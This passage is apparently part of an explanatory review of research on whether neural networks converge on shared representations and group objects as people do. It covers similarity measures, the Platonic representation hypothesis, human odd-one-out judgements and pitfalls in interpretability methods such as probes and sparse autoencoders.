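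In the example, CKA is 0.77. If the image network's activations for the car and the truck were 90 and 91 instead of 9 and 10, no item's nearest neighbors would change, and the first score would still be 0.7. But CKA would rise to 0.83, because it depends on how far the vehicles are from everything else. Huh and colleagues preferred nearest neighbors partly for this reason, since they doubt that the exact difference between an orange and Bill Gates needs to be the same in both networks.

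### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data, even if their designs, training goals and kinds of data differ. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and texts are the shadows in this comparison.

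Their first test covered 78 vision models. They counted how many of 19 classification tasks each model could solve, and measured mutual nearest neighbors (*k* = 10) on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved many tasks agreed closely with one another, while weak models differed both from one another and from the strong ones.

But the weak models also had different training data. Of the 78 models, 60 were fairly small networks trained by contrastive methods, which teach them to tell related inputs from unrelated ones. Many of these learned from synthetic images rather than photographs. They may disagree about photographs because they were trained on different synthetic images, rather than because they are less competent. To test the effect of competence alone, researchers would have to compare stronger and weaker models trained on the same data.

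The second test compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models. The match was closer for CLIP, whose training included captions, but weakened after CLIP was trained further on image labels. More detailed captions also made the match closer.

The highest score was only 0.16, where 1 would mean complete agreement and chance would give about 0.01. The networks therefore agreed more than chance would predict, but on average more than eight of every ten neighbors differed. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or reflects major differences.

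"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks to converge. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ. Second, if there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to be able to express it. Third, networks tend to find simple solutions, which rules out many complicated ones.

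The first reason seems the strongest, although it narrows the options and may still leave more than one. The second assumes that there is one best representation, which is part of what the hypothesis is supposed to explain. The third works only if the same things are simple for different networks, and what is simple for a convolutional network may not be simple for a transformer. Huh and colleagues themselves expect that systems built for one narrow task may not converge.

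### Convergence through shared statistics

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the hypothesis, for contrastive networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under suitable conditions, the best such network assigns vectors whose dot products equal, up to a constant, the score that Karkada and colleagues used to explain the circle of months. This score is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two observations occur together and how often they would do so by chance.

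Suppose that snow and skis are each present 10 percent of the time, and both are present 2 percent of the time. The score is then log(0.02/0.01), or log 2. If snow always produces one picture and one word, and skis do too, then the pictures occur together exactly as often as the words. Training will therefore push a network trained on pictures and a network trained on words toward the same score, log 2. Their scores will match for every pair, even though neither was trained on the other's data.

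The proof requires a one-to-one match between events, pictures and words, which real data don't provide. A photograph of snow has a particular angle and light that its caption leaves out. "I believe in the freedom of speech," an example that Huh and colleagues discuss, is hard to photograph. People also write about snow when they think it is worth mentioning, so the probabilities in text depend partly on writers' choices.

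For colors, at least, the statistics of pictures and text seem to lead to similar results. Huh and colleagues computed one arrangement of colors from how often they occur together in small photographs, and others from language models trained on text. The arrangements were roughly the same, and they resembled a standard map of how people perceive color differences.

Shared statistics in the data can explain why networks agree, whatever their internal workings. If many parts of the data reflect the same structure, as they do for the circle of months, even networks that learn from different parts can recover it. But this doesn't explain why the data has that structure. The networks may agree because of the seasons themselves, or because people everywhere write about them in similar ways.

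*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists representations common to many models among the regularities that a theory of deep learning should explain. The co-occurrence results show what an explanation could look like, since they predict the shape of a representation from measurable properties of the data.

### Translating without paired examples

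If two networks arrange things in the same way, it should be possible to translate between their representations without matched examples. Jha and colleagues did this in 2025 for text embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to whole texts. Their method uses embeddings from two models, with no information about which vectors belong to the same text. It searches for a translation that makes the first model's embeddings, as a group, resemble the second model's. Translating a vector to the second model and back must also return the original vector.

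A translation could turn every text about cats into one about dogs and still reverse the mistake on the way back, so the return trip alone can't show that the translation is correct. The method works only if the overall arrangement of the embeddings is distinctive. It could fail with the four seasons from the previous section, because their vectors form a perfect square. Turning the square by 90 degrees leaves it looking the same, so its shape can't be used to distinguish winter from spring. But the translated embeddings were close to the second model's real embeddings of the same texts, so the models must share much more detailed structure than this.

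This result is harder to dismiss as an accident of measurement than a similarity score, because each translation can be checked by whether it lands near the right text. However, it covers only models trained on text, which often learn from overlapping collections. It is good evidence that these models share an arrangement, but it doesn't show that a network trained only on pictures would have the same one. Koepke and colleagues argue that the successes in matching pictures with text come from restricted settings, such as collections with 100 categories, and don't carry over to large, varied data.

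### How the result depends on the measure

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of activations in a layer. Suppose researchers compare two unrelated layers, each with 4,096 activations, on 1,024 items. Each of the 16.8 million pairs of activations has a small covariance by chance, whose square averages 1/1,023. These squares add up to about 16,400 rather than zero. CKA depends on this total, so its chance level grows with the number of activations relative to the number of items. The chance level of mutual nearest neighbors depends only on *k* and the number of items.

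Depth causes a separate problem because researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair and report the best match. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 384 pairs, and the best of 384 chance scores will be higher than the best of 20.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that pictures no longer go with the right ones. They repeat the entire comparison, including the choice of the best layers, for many shuffles. If *s* is the real score and τ is a threshold that only 5 percent of shuffled comparisons should exceed, the corrected score is

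(*s* − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if *s* is below τ. With *s* = 0.7 and τ = 0.4, for example, the corrected score is 0.5.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original study. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which items are neighbors but not on the distances between them. This is a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbors.

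A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and the correction may itself remove a real trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the chance level of the best match grows with a representation's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which its activations vary substantially. In one family of language models, correcting the best match changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict this drop without comparing the models with anything. When they chose the middle or last layer in advance, the corrected CKA trend kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

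Even the agreement on neighbors is less detailed than it may seem. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest make up about 1 percent of the set, and the nearest neighbor of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. With millions of pictures, a vision model can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car, so the two models choose sensible neighbors that are different pictures.

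Koepke and colleagues tested this by enlarging the collection in which one vision model and one language model looked for neighbors:

| Collection | Score for *k* = 1 | Score for *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 picture-caption pairs | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Scores stayed stable as the collection grew for pairs of models that worked with the same kind of data, so having more candidates does not alone explain the drop. Agreement between pictures and text also stayed stable when *k* was always 1 percent of the collection. Koepke and colleagues infer that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange items differently within them. They also found that agreement improves with stronger language models but levels off for recent ones.

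Shi and colleagues confirm that scores stay nearly stable when *k* is a fixed share of the collection. They attribute the drop at least partly to a fixed *k* comparing the models at a finer scale. There is little dispute about the facts. Models can agree that two pictures show cars without agreeing on which cars are most alike, and between vision and language models there is good evidence only for the first kind of agreement.

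Another recent proposal has the same difficulty. You and colleagues (2026) compare minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items with the shortest possible total length of links. In the five-item example, the image network's tree links oak to pine, pine to cottage, cottage to car, and car to truck. The language network's tree shares only two of these links, pine to cottage and car to truck. The result mostly repeats the comparison of nearest neighbors, even though each tree spans the whole collection and so seems to test global structure. Every item's link to its nearest neighbor is always part of the tree, and Shi and colleagues, who review this work, found that these links made up about 88 percent of those shared by vision and language models.

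A philosophical critique, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), argues that measured agreement may partly reflect accidental correlations, and that the Platonic hypothesis needs a stricter account of what determines a representation's content. The corrected scores make it unlikely that agreement on nearest neighbors is purely accidental. The objection about content remains, because two networks can group the same pictures together for different reasons.

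### How superposition can hide agreement

Similarity scores can also be too low. Suppose two networks detect the same features, but one gives each feature its own unit while the other mixes three features equally in each unit. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculate in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* that, if the features are independent, the best match between a unit in the first network and one in the second has a correlation of only 1/√3, or about 0.58. When every unit mixes *n* features, the correlation is 1/√*n*.

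CKA has a similar problem, in that it can give a higher score to networks that have less in common. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) derives the expected score for two networks that store the same independent features in unrelated random mixtures. With *m* units and *n* features, it is roughly *m*/(*m* + *n*). Two networks that pack the same 1,000 features into 100 units would score about 0.09. By the same reasoning, two networks with 500 units and 1,000 features each would score about 0.17 even if they shared only half their features.

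This could also explain why larger models agree more. They have more units, so they may mix their features less, which could raise their agreement scores even if they share no more features than smaller models do. Width can therefore distort the comparison in two ways, by raising the agreement expected by chance and by reducing the agreement lost to superposition.

Longon and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to separate the features before comparing networks. They first trained pairs of small networks to store up to 64 known features, starting the two networks in each pair from different random weights. The two networks mixed their shared features in different ways. With 16 or 32 units, the autoencoder features matched much better than the original units, and with 32 the match was nearly complete. With only eight units the match got worse, perhaps because the two networks had stored different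 features.

In real image classifiers, separating the features increased the match between two vision transformers at both layers tested. For two copies of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, it increased the match in a deep layer but reduced it in a middle one. Longon and colleagues suggest that the middle layer had little superposition to undo, so the autoencoder's errors outweighed the benefit. That is plausible but hard to check, because nobody knows the true features of these networks.

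Liu and colleagues compared two vision models, DINO and CLIP. For most layers, one model's autoencoder features predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's original activations did. However, they trained the autoencoders for both models together, partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's. This favors features that predict the other model's activations, whether or not an autoencoder trained on either model alone would learn them. Training the autoencoders separately would be a fairer test, but the results would be harder to interpret because two autoencoders can learn different features even from the same data.

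### Agreement with other networks and agreement with people

None of these scores shows which concepts, if any, the networks share. A score of 0.16 could come from a shared distinction between plants and vehicles, or from a shared response to blue backgrounds. Even a unit that appears in many networks may not correspond to any word. Mu and Andreas's detector of vertical rails, for example, responded to cradles, buses and fire escapes. If every image network had such a unit, that would support the convergence part of the natural abstraction hypothesis but not the part about human compatibility.

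Networks can also agree because of how people design and train them, and such agreement doesn't show that human concepts are natural. The vision and language models in these studies learned mostly from photographs people took and text people wrote. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, and that designs have to suit the available computer hardware. Networks that might have developed other concepts may therefore never have been built.

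People can share a concept that different networks may not. Nearly every adult understands home ownership, but it is hard to see in a photograph. A vision model might never learn the concept, while a language model would have to. This difference would come from their training data and would not make the language model's concept less human-like.

Researchers can test whether different networks learn the same human concept by choosing the concept in advance and looking for it in networks that differ in both design and training data. They also need to intervene in each network, because two networks may both encode "tree" while only one uses it. The experiment on tree units comes closest so far, since ablating those units removed about half of the tree pixels from the generated images of churches. But nobody has yet tested a single concept this way across a broad range of networks, including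 some trained without human pictures or text.

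## Whether networks group things as people do

A network can have a reliable internal variable for "dog" and still place dogs closer to sofas than to wolves, perhaps because its training photographs showed many dogs indoors. Most people would group dogs with wolves. A probe for a single concept can't detect this difference because it doesn't measure how concepts are arranged relative to each other. Researchers look for the difference by comparing how similar concepts are in the network with how similar people judge them to be.

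### The odd-one-out task

Most recent studies use THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a task in which a person sees three of these objects and picks the one least like the other two. Nobody tells them which kind of similarity counts, so how alike two objects seem can depend on the third. A tomato and milk go together as food if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

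In total, 12,340 people made 4.7 million such choices. Even this large collection covers less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets. To predict the rest, researchers describe each object by a short list of numbers, called dimensions, none of which can be negative. The similarity *s* of two objects is the sum of the products of their numbers. The probability that people will pair objects *i* and *j*, and leave out *k*, is

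*P*(*i*, *j*) = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / (exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*s*ᵢₖ) + exp(*s*ⱼₖ)).

Suppose that four objects have these values on three dimensions:

| | Food | Drink | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wine | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Tomato and milk have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0 with the table. The model therefore predicts that people will pick the table as the odd one out with probability e²/(e² + 1 + 1), or 79 percent. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3, while the tomato has a similarity of 2 with each of them. The model then predicts that people will pick the tomato as the odd one out 58 percent of the time and pair it with milk only 21 percent of the time.

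A program finds the values by starting with random numbers on more dimensions than necessary and adjusting them to make people's choices as probable as possible. A penalty pushes most of the numbers to zero, and dimensions that apply to hardly any objects drop out. People then name each remaining dimension by looking at the objects with the highest values on it. One widely used version has 66 dimensions, which *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists under names such as "animal-related", "red" and "long or thin".

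Researchers can apply the same test to a network's activations. They compute the similarity of each pair of pictures in a triplet and count the picture outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) defines a network's odd-one-out accuracy as the share of human choices that this procedure reproduces. Guessing gives 33 percent, and no network can reach 100 percent because people disagree about many triplets. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) gives a ceiling of about 67 percent, which Hebart and colleagues estimated by collecting 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. A network that scores 50 percent is therefore about halfway between guessing and the ceiling.

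Random triplets mostly test broad distinctions. If one object in ten is an animal, only about one triplet in a thousand consists of three animals. So a network that separates animals from food and vehicles can score well even if it arranges the animals very differently from the way people do.

### The same choices for different reasons

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, fitted one set of dimensions to people's choices and another to those of a version of VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They based the network's choices on its activations just before the output, using 20 million triplets from 24,102 photographs of the same objects. They found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. The two sets of similarities correlated moderately (0.55).

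Two raters sorted the human and network dimensions, without knowing which were which, into those that were visual, such as "round" or "green", those that concerned meaning, such as "food-related", and those that were mixed. The human dimensions mainly concerned meaning, while the network's were mainly visual or mixed. Four other networks also leaned towards visual properties. The bias was smaller in one of these, CLIP, so training on captions may reduce it without removing it.

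Even dimensions that seem to match can differ. The closest pairs of human and network dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80. In one close pair, both dimensions were highest for pictures of animals, but the network's was very low for some other animals and high for cages and mesh. Mahner and colleagues had also used three standard methods to check what the network's dimensions stand for. They highlighted the parts of a picture that raise a dimension, generated pictures that maximise it, and edited the color, shape or background of existing pictures. All three methods seemed to confirm the labels, and only the comparison with people revealed the differences.

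The researchers then removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In many triplets, people and the network left out the same object for different reasons. For example, a person may pair a lemon with a banana because both are fruit, while the network pairs them because both are yellow. Odd-one-out accuracy can therefore be high despite a disagreement that would appear only if a yellow taxi replaced the banana.

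The instruction to focus on the object probably had little effect on how much people relied on meaning. When Mahner and colleagues asked a separate group to focus on the whole image, the two groups' choices agreed about as well as choices within the object group did (0.872 against 0.874).

A classifier's mistakes also provide evidence of how it groups things. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) compared these mistakes with a human hierarchy of categories. If a classifier gives a picture of an apple a probability of 40 percent for "apple" and 35 percent for "pear", the probabilities add up to at least 75 percent for "fruit", so the hierarchy accounts for much of the uncertainty. It would account for little if the 35 percent were on "motorcycle" instead. Most of the mistakes the researchers examined did not fit the hierarchy, because the classifier grouped pictures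 by visual traits such as color rather than by biology or use. But people also confuse things that look alike, so a fairer test would compare the classifier's mistakes with people's mistakes on the same pictures.

### Training networks on human judgements

The network may encode the information needed to group things by meaning but give it too little weight. These tests compute similarity from all the activations in a layer, whether they concern color or biology. *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that applying a linear transformation fitted to human judgements brings networks' similarities closer to those judgements. Since such a transformation only reweights what the layer already encodes, the improvement suggests that the layer already contained part of the human grouping, though not in the distances between raw activations.

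In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a teacher model to imitate human similarity judgements, then used it to retrain other vision models. The retrained models matched people better on both broad and fine distinctions, and also performed better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. This is a good reason to think that human groupings are useful to a network. It isn't evidence that networks arrive at these groupings by themselves, since the human judgements were part of the training.

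### Language models and finer distinctions

Language models can answer the odd-one-out question directly. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million choices from language models and from multimodal models, which also process pictures. From these choices they derived 66 dimensions that predicted further choices well. Most of the dimensions made sense to people, and objects formed clusters similar to those in human judgements.

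Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical. The similarities are less surprising than they would be in a network trained only on photographs, because the models learned from text in which people constantly group objects. Dimensions fitted to a model's answers describe those answers, but don't by themselves show that the model computes with those dimensions. The link to the computation is closer for VGG-16, because a weighted sum of its activations predicted each dimension with an *r*² above 0.75.

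How well models agree with people also depends on the kind of knowledge tested. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language models on about 4,442 words. The models matched people much better on features unrelated to the senses or movement than on features such as how something smells or which part of the body people use with it. Language models thus lack some of what people learn through their bodies. This differs from the problem with vision networks, which rely too much on appearance to match people.

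Agreement on broad categories can also hide disagreement about which members are typical. People regard a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, though they know that both are birds. Shani and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models match people's broad categories but capture finer distinctions, such as typicality, much less well.

Typicality also affects how well models agree with people about individual objects. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested 77 language models on 128 THINGS objects. The models' placement of an object matched people's more closely when the object was typical of its category, and less closely when its name had several meanings. Agreement was also higher for furniture and containers than for animals and food. These results show where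 models differ from people but not whether they encode typicality, since a model could place a robin exactly where people do and still treat a penguin as an equally good bird.

### Which language models agree best with people

Studdiford and colleagues mainly studied which features of a language model go with human-like groupings. They asked each model about 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to a lion: a banjo or a car?" and used the answers to build a 30-dimensional map of the objects. They then rotated, scaled and shifted each model's map to match a map based on human choices as closely as possible. A model's score is the share of the variance in the human map that its map reproduces.

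Instruction tuning, which trains a model further to follow instructions, was the strongest predictor of agreement with people. Wider layers and the ability to process longer texts also predicted better agreement. Larger models and those trained on more text agreed better as well, but neither factor mattered once the analysis adjusted for the others. Training on pictures made no difference before this adjustment and predicted slightly worse agreement after it, though this last result is uncertain because few of the models were multimodal.

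Instruction tuning may improve the measurement as much as it improves the model. An untuned model that often fails to answer the question produces a noisy map, even if its activations arrange objects as people do. Consistent with this, models' scores on an instruction-following test correlated at 0.68 with their agreement with people. Comparing activations before and after tuning would help settle the question. The other associations may not be causal either, because nobody varied one factor at a time.

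More capable models don't always group things more as people do. GPT-5.4's groupings matched people's less closely than those of some open models that scored much lower on a standard reasoning test. Groupings from FastText, a far smaller set of word embeddings, matched people's notably well. Much of how people group things therefore seems to be recoverable from simple statistics of word use, as the arrangement of the months of the year was.

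### Coarse categories

Two studies from 2026 changed how networks were trained, which gives better evidence about causes. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, asked how many categories a vision network has to distinguish before its similarities resemble people's. To make broad categories without labeling pictures by hand, they took another network's activations for over a million photographs. They split the photographs at the median along the direction in which the activations varied most, then split them again along the next two directions, which gave eight classes. They then trained a new network from random weights only to tell these classes apart.

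This network matched human similarity judgements better than an identical network trained on the usual 1,000 categories. With classes derived from CLIP, it also did better than every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP. Networks trained on only 10,000 photographs with coarse labels still did better than the 1,000-category network, which was trained on about a million. Larger networks with other designs showed the same pattern.

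This is probably because the training rewards a network for separating broad groups, and human choices in random triplets depend mostly on such groups. Mehta and Bonner report better agreement for 82 percent of individual objects and for all ten groups they examined, including animals and food. But these figures come from comparing each object with all the others, most of which belong to different groups, so they don't show that the network arranges dogs, wolves and mice among themselves as people do. The researchers accept that recognising specific things requires more than a few broad distinctions.

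People also influenced the eight classes. CLIP learned from captions, and AlexNet, another source of classes, learned from human categories. Eight handmade classes, which combined three distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor), worked nearly as well as CLIP's. Each label contains at most three bits, but choosing those bits took a lot of knowledge about pictures. Mehta and Bonner found similar trends with classes from DINOv3, which learned without labels or captions, so human naming doesn't seem to be essential.

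### Learning to learn

In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) propose that people group things as they do because they need to learn new tasks quickly. A painter cares about an apple's color and a hungry person cares about it as food, so a good representation should make either property easy to pick up. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, trains a network to be flexible in this way.

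The researchers used 7,251 features from a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP, each of which defined a task such as recognising small animals. In each round, a model received 120 pictures in sequence and predicted whether each one belonged to a hidden category. It received the correct answer after each prediction and had to work out the category from these answers. Its inputs were activations from one of four existing vision networks, whose weights stayed fixed. After training, the researchers kept only the model's first step, a linear transformation of these activations, and compared the transformed activations with the originals.

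Their score depends on how much probability a model gives to people's actual choices:

*R*² = 1 − (model's average −log *p*) / (average −log *p* from guessing).

A model that gave every human choice in a triplet a probability of ½, instead of the ⅓ expected from guessing, would score 1 − log 2/log 3, or about 0.37. The transformed activations scored higher than the originals on THINGS for all four networks.

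Demircan and colleagues also used a second dataset, with 123,043 choices from 448 people, in which some triplets contain three pictures from a single category. The transformation improved predictions for these too, except with CLIP, where it made no clear difference. These results are better evidence about fine distinctions than agreement across random THINGS triplets.

A control model practised the same tasks on the same pictures but had a separate output for each task, so it never had to work out which task it was doing. It matched people less well than the meta-learning model in most behavioral comparisons, so learning many tasks was not enough to explain the gains. Tasks based on textures and parts of objects, or on CLIP's raw activations, also generally helped less than tasks based on the autoencoder's features.

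The study used no human similarity judgements in training, but its tasks came from CLIP, so they reflect concepts that people mention in captions. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks inherit CLIP's biases. To test whether the need to learn quickly leads to human groupings by itself, researchers would need tasks that come from something other than human language, such as acting in a physical environment.

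### What comparisons with brains can show

Besides similarity judgements, researchers use recordings of brain activity to compare networks with people. Yamins and colleagues reported in 2014 that networks trained to recognise objects could predict the responses of neurons in the higher visual cortex of monkeys. At first, more accurate classifiers tended to predict these responses better. But Linsley and colleagues found in 2023 that as classifiers became still more accurate, they became worse models of inferotemporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects.

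In the same year, Bowers and colleagues argued that good predictions are weak evidence that a network resembles the brain unless an experiment tests which features produce them. For example, a brain region might respond to animals while a unit in a network responds to outdoor scenes. If 45 of 50 animal photographs were taken outdoors, but only five of 50 photographs of other objects were, the unit's activations would have a correlation of 0.8 with the region's responses and explain 64 percent of their variance, even though the outdoor setting is only a confounder.

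Accurate predictions also don't identify a single mechanism, because very different networks can make them. Storrs and colleagues found in 2021 that diverse networks all predicted human inferotemporal cortex well after training and fitting. Mehta and Bonner's eight-category networks agreed with higher visual cortex at least as well as the 1,000-category network did, in both people and macaques. An untrained network agreed best with the macaque recordings from V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. That network could not recognise anything, so its success must come from its convolutional design.

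A model's agreement with brain activity can also differ from its agreement with behavior. In the three people Demircan and colleagues studied, meta-learning improved predictions of activity in higher visual areas. The kind of task mattered a good deal for predicting people's choices but had no consistent effect on predictions of their brain activity. Du and colleagues report strong agreement between their models' dimensions and brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. This shows that the dimensions and the regions distinguish some of the same things, but not that they compute these distinctions in the same way.

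Even a very accurate model of a neuron can leave the neuron's function unclear. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used networks trained to predict the responses of individual macaque neurons. For each neuron, they found the photographs with the highest predicted responses, had a language model describe what these had in common, and generated new pictures from the description. For 96.1 percent of neurons in V4, a middle stage of visual processing, the new pictures had higher predicted responses than 95 percent of natural pictures. Because these responses were predicted, only new recordings could confirm that the descriptions fit the neurons as well as the models.

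## How a human label can misdescribe what a network computes

Researchers can check a label for part of an artificial network more thoroughly than they can check a description of a brain cell, because they can run the network on any input, randomize its weights or retrain it. These checks have exposed several ways a label can seem right but be wrong.

### When the probe does the work

A probe learns from labeled examples, so its score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language network, for parts of speech, using a scheme with 45 labels. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random. "Dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurs. Nothing in ELMo's training could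 have taught it these labels, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 middle units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 middle units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

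The three probes do equally well on the real task. But the second can memorize arbitrary labels almost as well as it learns real ones, so its score of 97.3 percent is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Barez and colleagues explain that a probe with low selectivity leaves open whether the network has the concept.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes scored 97.2 percent on ELMo's first layer, 96.6 percent on its second and 96.3 percent on an untrained network. The second layer's probe had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, although judging by accuracy alone, the layer seems to have gained almost nothing from training. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the other two probes rely more on recognizing individual words.

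Pimentel and colleagues object that random labels make the task unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored as the least selective on this control, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone, since a network that makes words easy to tell apart will help a probe memorize them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which penalizes memorizing without any tuning of the probe's size.

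The right control depends on which shortcut the researchers suspect. The random numbers in the AlphaZero study tested for memorized board positions, but not for confounders. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting activations from a language model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe might detect only an activation's position. To test this, the researchers shuffled the outcomes among activations from the same position, which kept the link between position and success but removed any other link between activations and outcomes. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real outcomes than on the shuffled ones.

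### When the examples mislead

People often label a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this for neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The questions from the website Quora that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels described someone taking an object out of a bag or pocket. Each set of sentences suggests a clear but different label.

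Two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences. Both found one in 20 of 25 sets that strongly activated a neuron, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. However, both also found one in 27 of 33 sets that scored highest along a random direction. Across the four collections in the study, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activations. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences in a collection that lie farthest along any direction are therefore probably near each other and have a lot in common, even if the direction means nothing to the network. A trait they share doesn't establish what the direction means, and the sentences farthest along it in another collection may share a different trait.

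Some directions keep their meaning across collections. The researchers took 915 common words and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent over five levels of a neuron's activation. In a single collection, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.6 percent of pairs showed a trend in the same direction in all four collections, but if the collections were independent, chance would produce this agreement in about one in 100 million pairs. The words involved most often were ones like "can", "is" and "are", which are not closely related to a concept like songs.

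According to *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), neurons that promote one particular next word may be less prone to the problem, especially if the examples come from a mixed collection. Looking beyond the top examples also helps, as it did with the image generator's supposed sofa unit.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders produce too many features for people to label, so researchers usually have a language model describe each feature from the text that activates it most strongly. They then test whether the description predicts where else the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to the Pythia language models and to copies of them with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions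 scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

A random network still turns each word into a consistent pattern of activations, and an autoencoder can find a feature for that pattern. One feature in an untrained copy was most active on the word "trainers". Its automatic description began with people who train others, but the top examples also included simulators for practicing tasks and a shop's range of Asics trainers, which are shoes. The label described only one meaning of the word, though the feature responded to the word itself. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word new random numbers as input, so that no consistent pattern remained, the scores fell to near chance.

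They don't conclude that features of trained models are meaningless. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words, while features in the random copies were still active on only one or a few. Some of the trained features were active on many words and still had accurate descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues also found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. The problem is therefore with the average score, which counts a feature that detects one word as much as one that detects an idea.

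Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. For example, they fixed its directions at random values, or let them move only a little from a random start. These are the scores they report for such restricted autoencoders and for fully trained ones:

| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
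|---|---|---|
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding specified concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Precise edits to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the partly restricted autoencoder could still learn a lot. It matched full training in the quality of its descriptions, but its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their random starts. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to its start. Two random directions in a layer with 2,304 activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

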